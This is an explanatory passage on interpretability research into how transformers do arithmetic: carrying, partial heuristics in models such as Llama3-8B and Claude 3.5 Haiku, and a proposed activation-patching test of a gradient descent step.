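Bai and colleagues added a training signal that penalised the two-layer network when its activations did not predict the running sums, and the network reached 99% accuracy. Another version reached 100% after training that started with full written working, from which the researchers removed a few tokens after each pass. In that network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieved the results it needed for each column.

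The training set had 80,800 examples, only about 0.1% of the possible products, so these networks could not have looked up the answers. A network of the same size succeeded with better training, so the standard network's failure wasn't due to a lack of capacity. A low score on a calculation therefore doesn't prove that this kind of network can't do it.

The layout of the digits can matter just as much. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network on the same task, without help with running sums. Accuracy was 1% in a single run with ordinary numbers and 78% to 89% in three runs with a space between the digits. The network represented the carry into each column as an angle on a ring.

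To test this, they took a problem with a carry of 10 into a middle column and patched in activations from a problem with a carry of 5. In up to 84% of cases, the digit changed to the one the smaller carry required. The two problems nearly always had the same column total before the carry, so the patched activations could hold either the carry itself or the total including it.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of integer multiplication to writing the problem as a single line. It reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough when the digit products are arranged in a grid.

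### Whether heuristics count as computation

These small networks show that a transformer can learn to carry, but they were trained only on arithmetic. In general-purpose models, the evidence points more towards partial rules, such as ones for estimating the answer or finding its last digit. It is an open question whether a model that solves new problems correctly with such rules has computed the answers.

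There is a good case that the model has calculated its answer, because the answer depends on the numbers in the question, and changing an internal value can change the answer in a predictable way. A calculation can use memorised pieces, as the schoolbook method does, or work differently from that method, as a slide rule does. It does not have to follow a method that people use.

One reason not to call a set of rules real computation is that it may work only for numbers like those in training. An algorithm for addition works for numbers of any length, and its user can say why. The method that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 needs an estimate that is off by less than 5. For a ten-digit sum, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. The method can't extend that far unless the model splits long numbers into shorter pieces. The rules sometimes fail even within their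 usual range. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B made a mistake, plenty of rules still applied to the problem, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less than when the model answered correctly.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different claims. A model that combines partial rules computes its answer from the inputs rather than recalling it. But it doesn't carry out the schoolbook method, and a test on short sums can't show that it would get long ones right.

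For a task such as gradient descent, the relevant steps are the ones in the prompt. If the model adds −2 and −6 to get a slope of −8, it doesn't matter whether the model carries digits or adds angles, as long as it then uses the slope to find the new w.

### Short sums and small models

Most of this evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. The studies of general-purpose models mainly tested answers given without written working, on problems with one or two operations and numbers below 1,000, which the models usually process as single tokens. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier. Wen and colleagues extend the work to sums of several long numbers in Qwen3-4B, where the activations group by the next output digit and, within each group, by the incoming carry.

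Larger models may use other methods, and models that write out thousands of tokens of working can split a calculation into steps small enough for simple rules to handle. Tracing such a calculation would take a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Patching also requires access to the network's activations, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial models.

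None of these studies traces a step of gradient descent, but the two-point problem would suit activation patching. Moving the second point from (2, 5) to (2, 6) changes the slope for w from −8 to −10. A researcher would run the model on both versions, look for activations that represent this slope, and copy them from the second run into the first. If the model uses the slope, w should change from 1.8 to 2 while b stays at 0.5. If nothing changes, the model may have recalled the answer, or the researcher may have patched the wrong activations.
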